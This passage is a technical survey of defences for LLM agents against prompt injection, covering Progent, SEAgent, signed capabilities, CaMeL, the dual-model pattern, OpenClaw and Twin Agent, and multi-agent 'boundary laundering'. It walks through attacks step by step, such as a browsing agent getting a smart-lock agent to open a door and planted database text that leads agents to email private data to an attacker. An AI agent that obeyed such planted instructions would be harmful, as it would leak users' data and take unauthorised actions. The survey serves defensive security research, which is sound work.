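Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. In the example, Alice's list of tasks leads the model to propose three more tools, which is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits messages to that name, which is a narrowing. If the planted email later tricks the model into adding the email-sending tool, the solver flags another expansion.

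The solver can detect that a policy has expanded, but not whether it should have. Alice's legitimate list and the stranger's instruction both arrive as text in an email, and both require new permissions. An approver must decide whether to allow the expansion. The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion. It therefore has the same difficulty as a checking model in telling a hijack from a repair, and rejecting every expansion blocks both.

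Narrowing a policy can also do harm, although Shi and colleagues treat it as safe. For example, a policy might allow Slack messages to anyone, and planted text might cause the model to treat the attacker's account as the user's. If the model then narrows the policy to allow messages only to that account, the change still satisfies monotonic confinement, because the old policy already allowed messages to the attacker.

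### What Progent's tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

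In these runs the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user. This makes the test harder, but it also means that monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the headline figures. Those figures came from the model's skill at writing tight policies and the strict enforcement of those policies. The first policy, without any updates, already brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%.

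The attack success rate fell to zero with a human reviewer, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. The result therefore gives little idea of how well a busy person would do. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least privilege should report wrongly denied calls and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. Progent appears to place a light burden on users, since only 6% of policy updates needed approval. In Progent's own tests, attacks aimed at the policy writer raised the success rate only marginally.

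Shi and colleagues also built a multi-agent system with a coordinator and six sub-agents, and applied a single Progent policy to all of them. Progent blocked more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. However, a Progent rule covers the tool and its arguments, not who asked for the call. *Delegation Without Trust* similarly objects that Progent and related systems decide whether a call is permitted without establishing on whose authority the agent makes it. If the user's task allows a payment, a shared policy will treat it the same whether the banking agent acts on the user's request or on a suggestion from the web agent. Developers can instead give each sub-agent its own policy, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

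### Mandatory access control and the smart lock

A check can also depend on the route a request took. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which does this through a form of mandatory access control. Under mandatory access control, central rules bind every component, and no component can grant permissions that the rules withhold.

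SEAgent is designed to prevent privilege escalation, defined broadly. For a user's request q, let T_q be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it. An action τ is an escalation if τ ∉ T_q, and a message from one agent to another counts as an action. Nobody can write out T_q in advance, so SEAgent approximates it with labels and rules.

Ji and colleagues' main multi-agent example is a home assistant. A user installs a third-party web-browsing agent without seeing its standing instructions, which make it ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door whenever the user runs a search. The browsing agent has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent does and obeys the request, which makes it a confused deputy. They got the same result with a benign browsing agent that had read planted text.

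A tool list for each agent would not help here, because unlocking doors is the smart-lock agent's job. SEAgent records every message and tool call in a graph and gives each agent, tool and database a set of labels. A tool's labels cover the kind of thing it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Each rule has three lines. The one that protects the door can be put in words as follows:

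- **Goal:** deny.
- **Path:** from any agent A, through any intermediary, to any tool B.
- **Rule:** A comes from an unverified source, and B's sensitivity is not low.

When the smart-lock agent tries to unlock the door, the graph shows a path from the browsing agent through the smart-lock agent to the lock. The browsing agent is unverified and the lock is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call. Unlike the operating system in Hardy's story, SEAgent also checks which agent prompted the request.

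SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it. Allowing by default interrupts fewer tasks but lets through any attack route that the rule writers did not foresee. SEAgent's published matching algorithm may leave such a gap. Ji and colleagues intend the wildcard in a path to cover indirect routes in general, but the algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length. If the software follows the algorithm literally, an attack could avoid a rule by going through one extra agent.

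SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. The rate was also zero in every category of InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, where attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 7% to 80% of the time, depending on the category. Both benchmarks test single agents. The evidence on confused deputies comes only from the smart-lock case, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for that kind of attack.

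Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's false alarms on a different set of tasks, API-Bank. It raised none in tasks that used one or two tools, but blocked 5.13% of tasks that used three or more. In both of the blocked cases, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues would avoid this in practice by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, though, so this label would let attackers use it to influence the agent's actions, which the rule was meant to prevent.

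The effect of SEAgent's rules on legitimate multi-agent work remains unmeasured. Ji and colleagues ran SEAgent on travel tasks with nine agents and mortgage tasks with five, and it completed slightly more of the travel tasks and clearly more of the mortgage tasks than an undefended system. But because the tools were simulated, they skipped the labels and did not enforce the rules, so the rules could not have blocked legitimate work.

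### What a signature proves

An agent can digitally sign each message with a secret key. The receiver can then verify that the holder of the key sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way.

Safin and colleagues tested signatures and permissions separately in their four-agent pipeline. Before carrying out an action, the Executor normally requires a signed token that is valid once and for one task, and a policy check on the action and the resources it touches. The attacker in this test had taken over the Validator's role and held the signing key.

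| Authorisation in use | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The attacker had the key and could sign anything, so the token added no protection. The token might still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test that. They ran this comparison only once, on 60 tasks.

Their first policy copied the labels used to score the results, so its 0% shows only that the Executor enforced the policy it was given. They therefore wrote a second policy by hand, without using the labels, and again no unsafe task ran. The same team wrote the tasks and both policies, so this result is modest evidence that such a policy would be right in practice.

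A permission check can only block actions, so it cannot reverse the Validator's wrongful refusal of a legitimate task. The pipeline therefore also needed the Observer, the model that strips out forged approvals. The Observer greatly reduced wrongful refusals, and no unsafe task was executed as a result. In a separate test on 120 texts, it flagged every forged approval and no clean text, mostly because the forgeries were conspicuous.

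Paul and Nandy report a much larger benefit from signatures. Each message in their system carries a signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it, and receivers set unsigned messages aside. This reduced the success rate of instructions passed between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They explain that a valid signature cannot be forged through planted instructions.

Signatures can stop an outsider from impersonating an agent, but a legitimate agent can still repeat planted text. When the file-reading agent passes on a fake error report, it signs the message with its own key. The signature proves that this agent sent the message, but not who wrote the report. The attacks in the 2025 experiments spread this way, so signatures alone would not have stopped them.

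The 2.8% is also hard to reconcile with Paul and Nandy's own account. They tested four kinds of attack between agents and credit signatures with preventing three. The fourth, which floods the receiver with text, succeeded in 28% of attempts. If signatures did not change that rate, the average over the four could not fall below 7%. The record of contributors may have helped block attacks, or the test messages may have come from outside and lacked signatures, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell.

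Signing permissions can offer more protection than signing messages. *AgentCap* (2026) revives Hardy's capabilities as signed permissions. Each capability belongs to one agent in one session and limits the action, resource, lifetime and budget. An agent can delegate only authority that it holds. With GPT-5.4, *AgentCap* reduced attack success to zero on both AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Delegation limits would have stopped the browsing agent from granting permission to open the door. They offer less protection when an orchestrator with broad authority acts on a false report, because it may be entitled to delegate the harmful action.

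### A permitted action with a harmful argument

Sometimes the user's task requires the same tool that the attacker wants. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a homeowner asks an agent to grant door access to their daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. Text planted in the message substitutes the attacker's ID, so the agent grants access as the user asked, but to the attacker.

A list of permitted tools cannot prevent this. A rule like SEAgent's could block any grant of access that follows an untrusted message, but it would also block the daughter's access. Progent could restrict the ID, but its policy writer would have to get the correct ID from the same message.

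Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, argues that each argument in a call needs its own source of authority. For example, a log from a failed software build may supply the path of the broken file, but not the value that marks a change as approved, even if the log contains the word "approved". Many systems check only that a call has the right format. Across 192 test cases, such a check allowed unauthorised execution every time, while checking the authority behind each field allowed none and still passed the legitimate actions.

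Some arguments are small programs, such as shell commands or changes to source code. Checking only whether an agent may run a command offers little protection if the attacker chooses the command. Santos-Grueiro therefore has trusted code determine the effect of the call, such as which files it would change, and authorise only that effect. In 400 live coding episodes, no unauthorised action got through, and the agents safely completed 231 of the tasks. Another 61 stopped because the proposed change lacked authorisation, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as badly formed output.

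This approach limits the attacker's choices but doesn't always eliminate them. If the system has a trusted record of the daughter's ID, it can reject any ID that doesn't match. If the message is the only source, the system can check that the ID is well formed, but not that it is hers. Similarly, *ToolFence* (2026) can require an argument to come from a named field in a particular tool's output. This stops an agent from taking a payee's account number from an unrelated web page, but it doesn't help if the attacker wrote the invoice that the user wants to pay.

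### Who writes the policy

Each of these systems enforces its rules as written, including any mistakes in them. Even specialists make such mistakes. Santos-Grueiro's audit of policies covering 24 tools and 149 fields initially found 18 problems, nine of them serious. They included approvals accepted in ordinary language and rules that allowed a value meant for one field to be used in another.

Shi and colleagues consider it impractical for people to write rules for each step of every possible task, so they have a model write them. Progent still lets an organisation, a developer or a user set lasting rules that take priority over the model's. If the organisation forbids payments above a certain amount, no rule the model writes later can permit a larger payment. This division seems sensible because people can get a few firm prohibitions right more easily than a new policy for every request.

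A model can mislabel tools. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 label 80 tools and compared its labels with those of human annotators. Overall agreement was high, with a Cohen's κ of 0.95 (a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect), but κ was only 0.77 for sensitivity. The model rated a tool that opens web addresses as low in sensitivity, while the annotators rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. Many of SEAgent's rules exempt low-sensitivity tools, so one wrong label can disable the protection without anyone noticing. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that people review the labels.

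The danger is greater when the model writes rules after reading untrusted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may relax its limits when a tool returns adversarial content. The solver detects such a change, but the change still takes effect if the approver accepts it.

In *ToolFence*, an isolated model writes the whole permission plan from the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions. The model never sees web pages, files or other agents' reports, so text planted there cannot influence the permissions. However, it must decide before the task begins which tools the agents will need and where each sensitive value may come from.

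## Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

*ToolFence* fixes an agent's permissions before any outside text arrives. Other designs also fix its actions in advance. A planner chooses them based on the user's request, without reading any web page, file or email that a stranger could have written. A separate model that cannot call tools reads those. This separation is meant to keep planted text from reaching the planner.

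### Control-flow integrity

This idea has a precedent in ordinary software. Many attacks overwrite part of a running program's memory so that the program jumps to code its author never meant it to use, such as a sensitive system function. To prevent this, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Control-Flow Integrity* that a program be allowed to follow only the paths in a control-flow graph, a predetermined map of which code can hand control to which. They derived the graph by analysing the finished program, then inserted a check before each jump whose destination the program computes while running.

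One example is a sorting routine that takes a comparison function as an input. The program has two such functions, "less than" and "greater than", and both carry the same label. The routine calls a function only if it has that label, so an attacker cannot redirect the call to unrelated code. But an attacker could swap one comparison for the other and still pass the check, and the program would sort its list backwards.

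Abadi and colleagues assume that the attacker can change anything in the program's data memory. Even then, the attacker cannot make the program leave its control-flow graph. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not stop attacks that stay within the graph.

An agent has no finished program to analyse, so a plan determined only by trusted input takes the place of the control-flow graph. The planner has to write a new plan for every request and finish it before seeing any text that an attacker could have influenced.

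### The dual-model pattern

An early design of this kind came from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It has a planner, which can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and cannot. Between them sits a controller made of ordinary code. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the parts work together as follows:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
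2. The planner asks for the latest email and gives the result a name, VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the actual email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
4. The planner asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The planner handles only the names that stand for the email and the summary, and never sees their text. Willison expects the quarantined model to "go rogue at any moment", much as Abadi and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the program's data. He therefore forbids passing the model's output to the planner unless the controller can check it against a fixed list of answers, such as "invoice" and "newsletter". An attacker could still cause the wrong choice, but could not use the answer to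 send the planner an instruction.

Willison calls his solution "pretty bad". Any later feature that leaks untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection, and an attacker can still use the displayed summary to trick the user into copying private data somewhere unsafe. He had first considered asking the user to approve every action, but expected people to click "OK" without reading.

The pattern also doesn't stop permitted actions from running with harmful arguments. If the planner needs an address from an email, the quarantined model has to extract it, and whoever wrote the email can supply a false one.

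### How CaMeL handles a task

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, which keeps the two models but has the planner write a whole program before anything runs. Ordinary code then checks the values going into each tool call.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give an example that shows why both parts matter. A user's agent retrieves an invoice from a supplier called Acme. An attacker has tampered with the invoice, which now contains a malicious instruction and the attacker's own account number. If the user had asked CaMeL to find this invoice in their email and pay it, the planner might write a program like this:

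```
email   = find_email("Acme invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined("Get the account number and amount", email)
send_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

CaMeL would then handle the task in these steps:

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It has not seen the invoice.
2. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the first line. It attaches a record to the email of where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls this record a capability, although it works more like a label than like the tokens Hardy proposed.
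3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return an account number and an amount in the required format. The planted instruction may affect this answer, but the model has no tool with which to carry it out. The extracted values keep a record of their origin.
4. Before making the payment, the interpreter runs the payment tool's policy, a short function that examines the values and their records. Suppose the policy accepts an account number only if it comes from the user's saved payees. This number came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment.

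The program and the policy stop different attacks. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) mentions a bill in AgentDojo's banking tasks that tells the agent to also pay the attacker a fixed sum. The program above has only one payment line, so no text in a bill can produce a second payment. But the program does not protect the payment the user did request. Without the policy, that money would go to the attacker's account, even though the program ran exactly as the planner wrote it.

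Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's protection of values therefore depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool. A strict policy can also block legitimate actions, as the one above would with a genuine invoice from a supplier the user has never paid.

### What the plan guarantees

The guarantee is easier to see in the notation of Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*. Let T be the trusted input, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions. Let U be all the untrusted text, and Iₜ the history of the run up to step t. An ordinary agent chooses its next action Aₜ using all three:

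Aₜ = π(T, U, Iₜ)

Here π stands for the model's way of choosing, and U can affect every choice. A plan-first system computes the plan P from trusted input alone:

P = π_plan(T)

The interpreter then runs only P, so every tool call is one that P provides for. Text planted in U cannot add a call, either to a tool that P already uses or to a new one.

Planted text can still alter any value the system takes from U, within the limits of the required format and the tool's policy. If the plan branches or loops on such a value, the planted text can also influence which of the permitted paths the run takes.

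*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model with machine-checked proofs. In the dual-model pattern, an injection can corrupt only the quarantined model's answers. That can be enough to leak data, even though the attacker adds no action to the plan. Suppose the plan gives the quarantined model a stranger's email and the user's calendar and asks it to draft a reply. The email could make the model put private appointments into the draft, which the plan then sends.

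A label on the draft could stop the leak, but in Dongol's example it also blocks the legitimate reply. Asking the user to approve the exact message allows the reply and blocks the leak, except for what an observer might infer from timing. Approving the email tool in general does not work, because an injected call can use up the approval before the planned call is made.

### Keeping the planner's input clean

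The guarantee fails if untrusted text gets into T. A malicious tool can introduce such text through its description, which the planner reads to learn what the tool does. The tool can therefore influence the plan before returning any output. SPA, Girrens and Wang's plan-first system, has a mode that avoids this. A model invents descriptions of the tools the request seems to need, the planner works with those, and the system then matches them to the installed tools. In this mode SPA completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, mostly because the matching failed in about three-quarters of runs.

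Untrusted text can also reach the planner through memory. If a user asks on Tuesday to pay the invoice from Monday, an agent that puts the invoice into the planner's context no longer keeps the planner separate from untrusted text. SPA shows the planner only a description of each stored result and fetches the contents while the plan is running.

Letting a planner adapt to errors can expose it to influence from untrusted text. CaMeL lets its planner try again when a program fails, up to ten times by default according to Hu and colleagues. With each retry, the planner learns at least that something went wrong, and planted text may have caused the failure. This is much less information than a full error report, but it still reaches the planner from the untrusted side. To close this channel, SPA calls its planner only once per request and ends the task if the plan fails.

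*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how a fixed program can also leak data indirectly. For example, if a loop fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. These leaks threaten confidentiality more than control flow.

### Results on AgentDojo

Two teams measured plan-first systems on AgentDojo. Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Girrens and Wang ran SPA with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. The teams also used different attack styles, so only rows from the same team are comparable.

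| System | Tested by | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | Hu and colleagues | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | Hu and colleagues | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| SPA, fixed plan only | Girrens and Wang | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| SPA, fixed plan and checks on values | Girrens and Wang | 29.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Part of the loss came from the test setup, because Hu and colleagues cut the planner's attempts from ten to three to save computing time. They report that the original paper measured about 35% utility. The model probably matters too, since writing a correct program in advance is harder than choosing one step at a time. A more capable planner might well lose less utility.

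The SPA results separate the effect of the plan from the effect of checking values. With the plan alone, four of 949 attacks succeeded, all against the same banking task. Adding the checks stopped those four and cut utility by 24 percentage points. More than half of the runs ended when a check rejected the plan, typically because an untrusted tool output would have become an input to a sensitive tool.

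The trade-off looks poor on AgentDojo, which is not a good test of it because its planted instructions mostly ask for an additional action, and a fixed plan prevents that anyway. An attacker who expected a fixed plan would leave the actions alone and change an account number or an address. The 0.4% therefore shows that fixing the plan works against the attacks it is designed for, but it is weak evidence of how often altered values would do harm.

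### The cost of planning before reading

A plan-first system does not need to distinguish a hijack from a legitimate repair, because it runs only the steps the planner wrote in advance. If it receives a report that the sales spreadsheet needs converting, it converts the file only if the plan already includes that step. An attacker who planted the report gains nothing except perhaps a strange summary, but if the file really is in an old format and the plan has no conversion step, the user gets no summary.

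The planner can prepare for problems by including branches in the plan, such as "if the file does not open, convert it". Each branch restores some of the adaptability that makes agents useful, but also adds a permitted path that planted text could trigger. A plan with a branch for every possible problem would permit almost anything.

A planner that is not allowed to read untrusted text cannot plan a request whose actions are specified in that text. In the Progent example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's email. The planner cannot list the actions without reading the email, so a strict plan-first system has to refuse or ask the user to spell out the tasks.

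Debugging software is similar, because each attempt depends on how the previous one failed. Hu and colleagues tested an agent on 232 bug-fixing tasks from real software. They treated the bug reports as untrusted and blocked all communication from the model that read them to the model that wrote the fix. The agent fixed none of the bugs, while an undefended agent using the same model, GPT-5.2, fixed 61.2%. This failure was almost inevitable, because the second model had no description of the bug. The test did not include CaMeL, whose program could at least have passed the report to a quarantined model.

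A system can also obtain a guarantee with a single model, with a similar drawback. Dongol proves that planted text cannot cause new leaks if the system withdraws every tool that an injection could call before the first untrusted read and never restores them. The proof assumes that each injection produces one call and that secrets do not affect when the model obeys one. Withdrawing the tools after reading an untrusted email but before reading a secret is too late, because the model may already hold other private data. Under this rule, an agent can still summarise an email but cannot reply to it.

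### A reader and an actor in OpenClaw

Other designs let some information from untrusted text reach the agent that acts. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) splits an email assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, into two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader sees the raw emails but can only store a summary, which is all the actor sees before it sends any email. The reader must write the summary in JSON, with separate fields for the sender, subject, content and any action items.

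Of 22,899 attack texts from a public contest, 649 succeeded against an undefended single agent running GPT-5 mini. Each defence was tested on those 649.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | 100% |
| JSON summary, one agent | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, ordinary text | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents and JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

Cheng and Tsao credit most of the improvement to isolation, which by itself helped far more than the JSON format did. But the attacker's content still reached the actor through the reader's summaries, 63.7% of which they report contained injected content. Their detector looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, so it may have counted some harmless addresses and missed reworded instructions. Even so, the actor must have read a good deal of planted material and mostly ignored it.

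The platform guarantees that the reader agent cannot send email. Cheng and Tsao go further, describing a defence that holds however convincing an injection is. Their own results contradict this for isolation alone, because two attacks succeeded against the actor through ordinary summaries. With JSON added, no attack succeeded, but that result covers only GPT-5 mini's responses to 649 fixed texts. Cheng and Tsao did not test any texts written to survive being summarised.

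The selection of attacks also makes every defence in the table look more effective than it is. The top row shows 100% because the test set includes only attacks that had already worked once. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even with no defence. The paper doesn't report such a repeat, or how many ordinary tasks the two agents complete. The large gap between one agent and two is still informative because both setups faced the same selected attacks.

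Another reason for caution about multi-agent systems in general is that Magentic-One also gives web browsing and code execution to different agents, and Triedman and colleagues still hijacked it. The OpenClaw actor had a much narrower job than an orchestrator and did not have to work around errors, which may be why so few of the summaries influenced it.

### Short hints in Twin Agent

Twin Agent, the design that Hu and colleagues propose, limits how much text can cross. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take privileged actions. A Safe Agent takes the actions but does not read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. In the notation used above, the Safe Agent's action is

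Aₜ = π_s(T, Hₜ, Iₜ), where Hₜ is a hint of at most b characters

The limit b is the hint budget. Hu and colleagues argue that a useful hint can be short because the two agents already share most of the context, while tricking a strong model takes long text. A budget between those two lengths should therefore allow useful hints but leave too little room for an attack. They also add a detector that blocks suspicious hints and remind the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted.

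With a budget of 100 characters and GPT-5.2, Twin Agent repaired 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent, and the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 97.0% to zero. On AgentDojo, with a budget of 200 characters, it let through 0.1% of attacks and completed 62.9% of tasks. This matched the undefended agent's utility, whereas CaMeL had lost half of it. Twin Agent's completion rate on workplace-messaging tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains on other tasks offset this drop in the average.

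Larger character budgets raised both utility and the success rate of attacks on the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues measured utility on only 20 tasks for this comparison, so it is better evidence of the direction of the trade-off than of which budget is best. At budgets of 50 and 100 characters, a task cost about twice as much to run as without the defence.

Hu and colleagues also designed an attack against Twin Agent itself. An attacking model refined short hints over many attempts, and a planted text then instructed the Explore Agent to copy one to the Safe Agent. The Explore Agent could be made to copy the hint every time. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 runs, and in 11 of those the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action (4.7% of all runs). When they repeated the 11 runs five times each, none of the attacks succeeded, so chance played a large part.

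This was a fairly weak attack. None of the refined hints had worked on the Safe Agent in a single step, and Hu and colleagues did not refine them over several steps because of the expense. The 100-character limit applies to each hint, so a long task could include many times that in total, and an attacker could spread a story over several hints.

Control-flow hijacking is also a harder case for this design than the attacks in the test, which asked the agent to delete a file or write a code into one. A crude order like these may need a long text to overcome a model's training, but a claim that a file needs converting first fits easily within 100 characters and looks like the kind of advice the hint channel is meant to carry.

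### Guarantees and test results

The designs differ most in what the acting side can receive from the untrusted side, and this determines which claims hold by construction.

| Design | What reaches the planner or acting agent | Guaranteed by construction | Depends on a model's behaviour or on policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Names of stored values, and choices from a fixed list | Planted text cannot give the planner instructions | Whether the values are right |
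| CaMeL | Signs that a program failed | No call outside the current program | Whether altered values get past the policies |
| SPA | Nothing from the current run | No call outside the plan | Whether the policies are right |
| OpenClaw pipeline | A summary | The reader cannot send email | Whether the actor obeys the summary |
| Twin Agent | Short hints | The Explore Agent cannot take privileged actions, and hints stay short | Whether the Safe Agent obeys a hint |

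Hu and colleagues call Twin Agent "secure-by-design" but also state that it has no formal guarantees. In the looser designs, each description can be true of a different agent. OpenClaw and Twin Agent place firm limits on the agent that reads untrusted text, but the agent that can do harm must still judge a message that an attacker may have shaped. For that agent, both designs are in-band defences that give the attacker a narrower channel.

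A guarantee by construction also depends on the software matching the design. Dongol's proofs assume, among other things, that models can reach tools only through the monitor, which is false if an agent has its own unmonitored browser. They also assume that attackers cannot write to any source the plan treats as trusted, which is false if the plan trusts a shared calendar that accepts invitations from strangers.

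## Why secure agents can form an insecure system

A plan-first system keeps an agent to its plan only if the planner has read nothing but trusted input. An agent that works alone plans mostly from the user's request, but a sub-agent plans from the orchestrator's request, part of which may have been copied from a web page or a database. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents that each run CaMeL do not, in general, form a protected system.

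Boundary laundering is a failure in which one agent's untrusted data reaches another agent as a trusted instruction. Triedman and colleagues had already hijacked systems whose agents resisted prompt injection individually, but those agents were protected only by their training. In boundary laundering, ordinary code restricts each agent to its plan, and the attack succeeds even though no agent departs from its plan.

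### Three protected agents and one planted instruction

The demonstration uses an orchestrator, a database agent that can run queries, and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. Each runs its own CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both planner and quarantined model, and no security policies. The user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising all the job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

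The orchestrator's planner writes a program that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
raw_info = database_agent("Retrieve the complete job applicant information.")
summary  = ask_quarantined("Summarise the following", raw_info)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)
```

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The database agent receives the instruction in the first line. The orchestrator's planner chose every word of it before anyone had read the database, so it is clean. The database agent's planner writes a program with one query.
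2. The query returns the records along with the planted instruction. The database agent passes them back as a stored value that its planner never sees.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarises the records, and the planted instruction survives the summary. The orchestrator's planner doesn't see this value either.
4. The third line joins the summary to a sentence and sends the result to the notification agent, which takes the whole message for its user's request. Its planner therefore reads the planted instruction, and writes a program that messages Julie and then emails the attacker.

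The orchestrator and the database agent run the same programs with and without the attack. Only the notification agent's program changes, because its planner was the only one that read the attacker's text. In the notation of the last section, a planner computes P = π_plan(T) from trusted input T. The notification agent's planner still does this, but its T now contains part of the untrusted text U.

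Turning on a policy for the email tool might not have stopped the attack. The notification agent's planner wrote the attacker's address into the agent's program as text, so the interpreter would presumably record the address as part of the request. A policy that accepts only addresses from the request would then allow the email. The orchestrator's interpreter has the information needed to catch the attack, a record that the summary came from a database, but that record is not passed to the notification agent.

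Peters-Gill and colleagues do not report how often this attack succeeds, but one success is enough to refute the idea that protecting each agent always protects the system.

Attackers can exploit the same kind of handover in commercial products, although the known case did not involve CaMeL. AppOmni, a software security company, found that text planted in ServiceNow's Now Assist platform could lead one agent to recruit another to take unauthorised actions, even with the platform's protection features on. An attacker could use this to copy corporate data, change records and gain privileges (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni's head of research described it as expected behaviour under certain default settings, which let agents discover and recruit each other.

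### An attack that fails against individually protected agents

Running CaMeL on each agent does stop some attacks on whole systems. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system with the same three roles, in which the database has a public table and a private table that holds employees' social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the user has permission.

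An unprivileged attacker plants text in the public table. When a privileged user later asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent reads the planted text along with the answer and fetches the private numbers. It then gets the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them to the attacker. Without a defence, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 queries, GPT-4.1 leaked them about once in every 17 to 56, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

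This attack works only if the database agent runs a query that nobody asked for. If the agent uses CaMeL, its planner writes the query from the question about Mark before the database returns any rows, so nothing in the table can add a second query. Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the system with GPT-5.2 and CaMeL on each agent. None of the five attacks they tried succeeded, and the system still answered all the ordinary questions.

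Five trials are very few for an attack that usually fails. At GPT-4.1's undefended rates, five attempts in a row would all fail 74% to 91% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues also give no undefended rate for GPT-5.2. The argument about the missing query is much better evidence than the 0% result.

The two attacks differ in which agent the attacker must hijack. In *OMNI-LEAK*, the attacker needs data that the user never requested, so the first agent to change its plan must be one that received a clean instruction. In the job-applicant example, the user's request already carries the sensitive data to an agent that can send it out, so the attacker only has to change the plan of the last agent in the chain, which receives the laundered text.

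Naik and colleagues also found that a model's trained resistance does not reliably carry over to a system. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack when it filled all three roles. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the sub-agents, the system leaked about once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had reworded the attacker's instruction in a way that hid its purpose from the orchestrator.

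The study also compared the multi-agent system with a single agent. For this comparison, the attacker's goal was changed to copying private data into the public table, which the database agent can do alone. Putting an orchestrator in front of the database agent made attacks succeed three to five times as often with GPT-4.1, but slightly less often with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding agents can therefore increase risk, but the effect depends on the model.

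### The claim that protection does not compose

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove a general result about systems in which agents call other agents as tools. They write such a system as M = (A, H, T), where A is the set of agents, H is a tree showing which agent can call which, and T is the set of tools. If Aᵢ can call Aⱼ, Aᵢ is the parent and Aⱼ is the child, and the child treats the parent as its user. The real user talks only to the root agent.

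Control-flow integrity has the same meaning as before, but here it can belong to a single agent or to the whole system. The proof also needs an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

- **(i)** For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction leads the agent to call that tool and return the result.
- **(ii)** For any agent, any two of its tools and any input to the first, some instruction leads the agent to call the first tool with that input, then call the second with an input that depends on the result. The two tools can be the same, and either can be another agent.

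This asks very little of a useful agent. "Look up the applicants and send Julie a summary" is an instruction of the second kind.

The claim is that a system M with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted values lacks control-flow integrity, even if each of its agents has control-flow integrity. The proof starts with an agent Aᵢ that has such a tool. Since M is a tree with at least two agents, Aᵢ has a child or a parent.

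Suppose first that Aᵢ has a child, Aⱼ. By part (ii), some instruction makes Aᵢ call the untrusted tool and then call Aⱼ with an instruction that depends on the tool's output. The plan that Aⱼ writes then depends on untrusted data.

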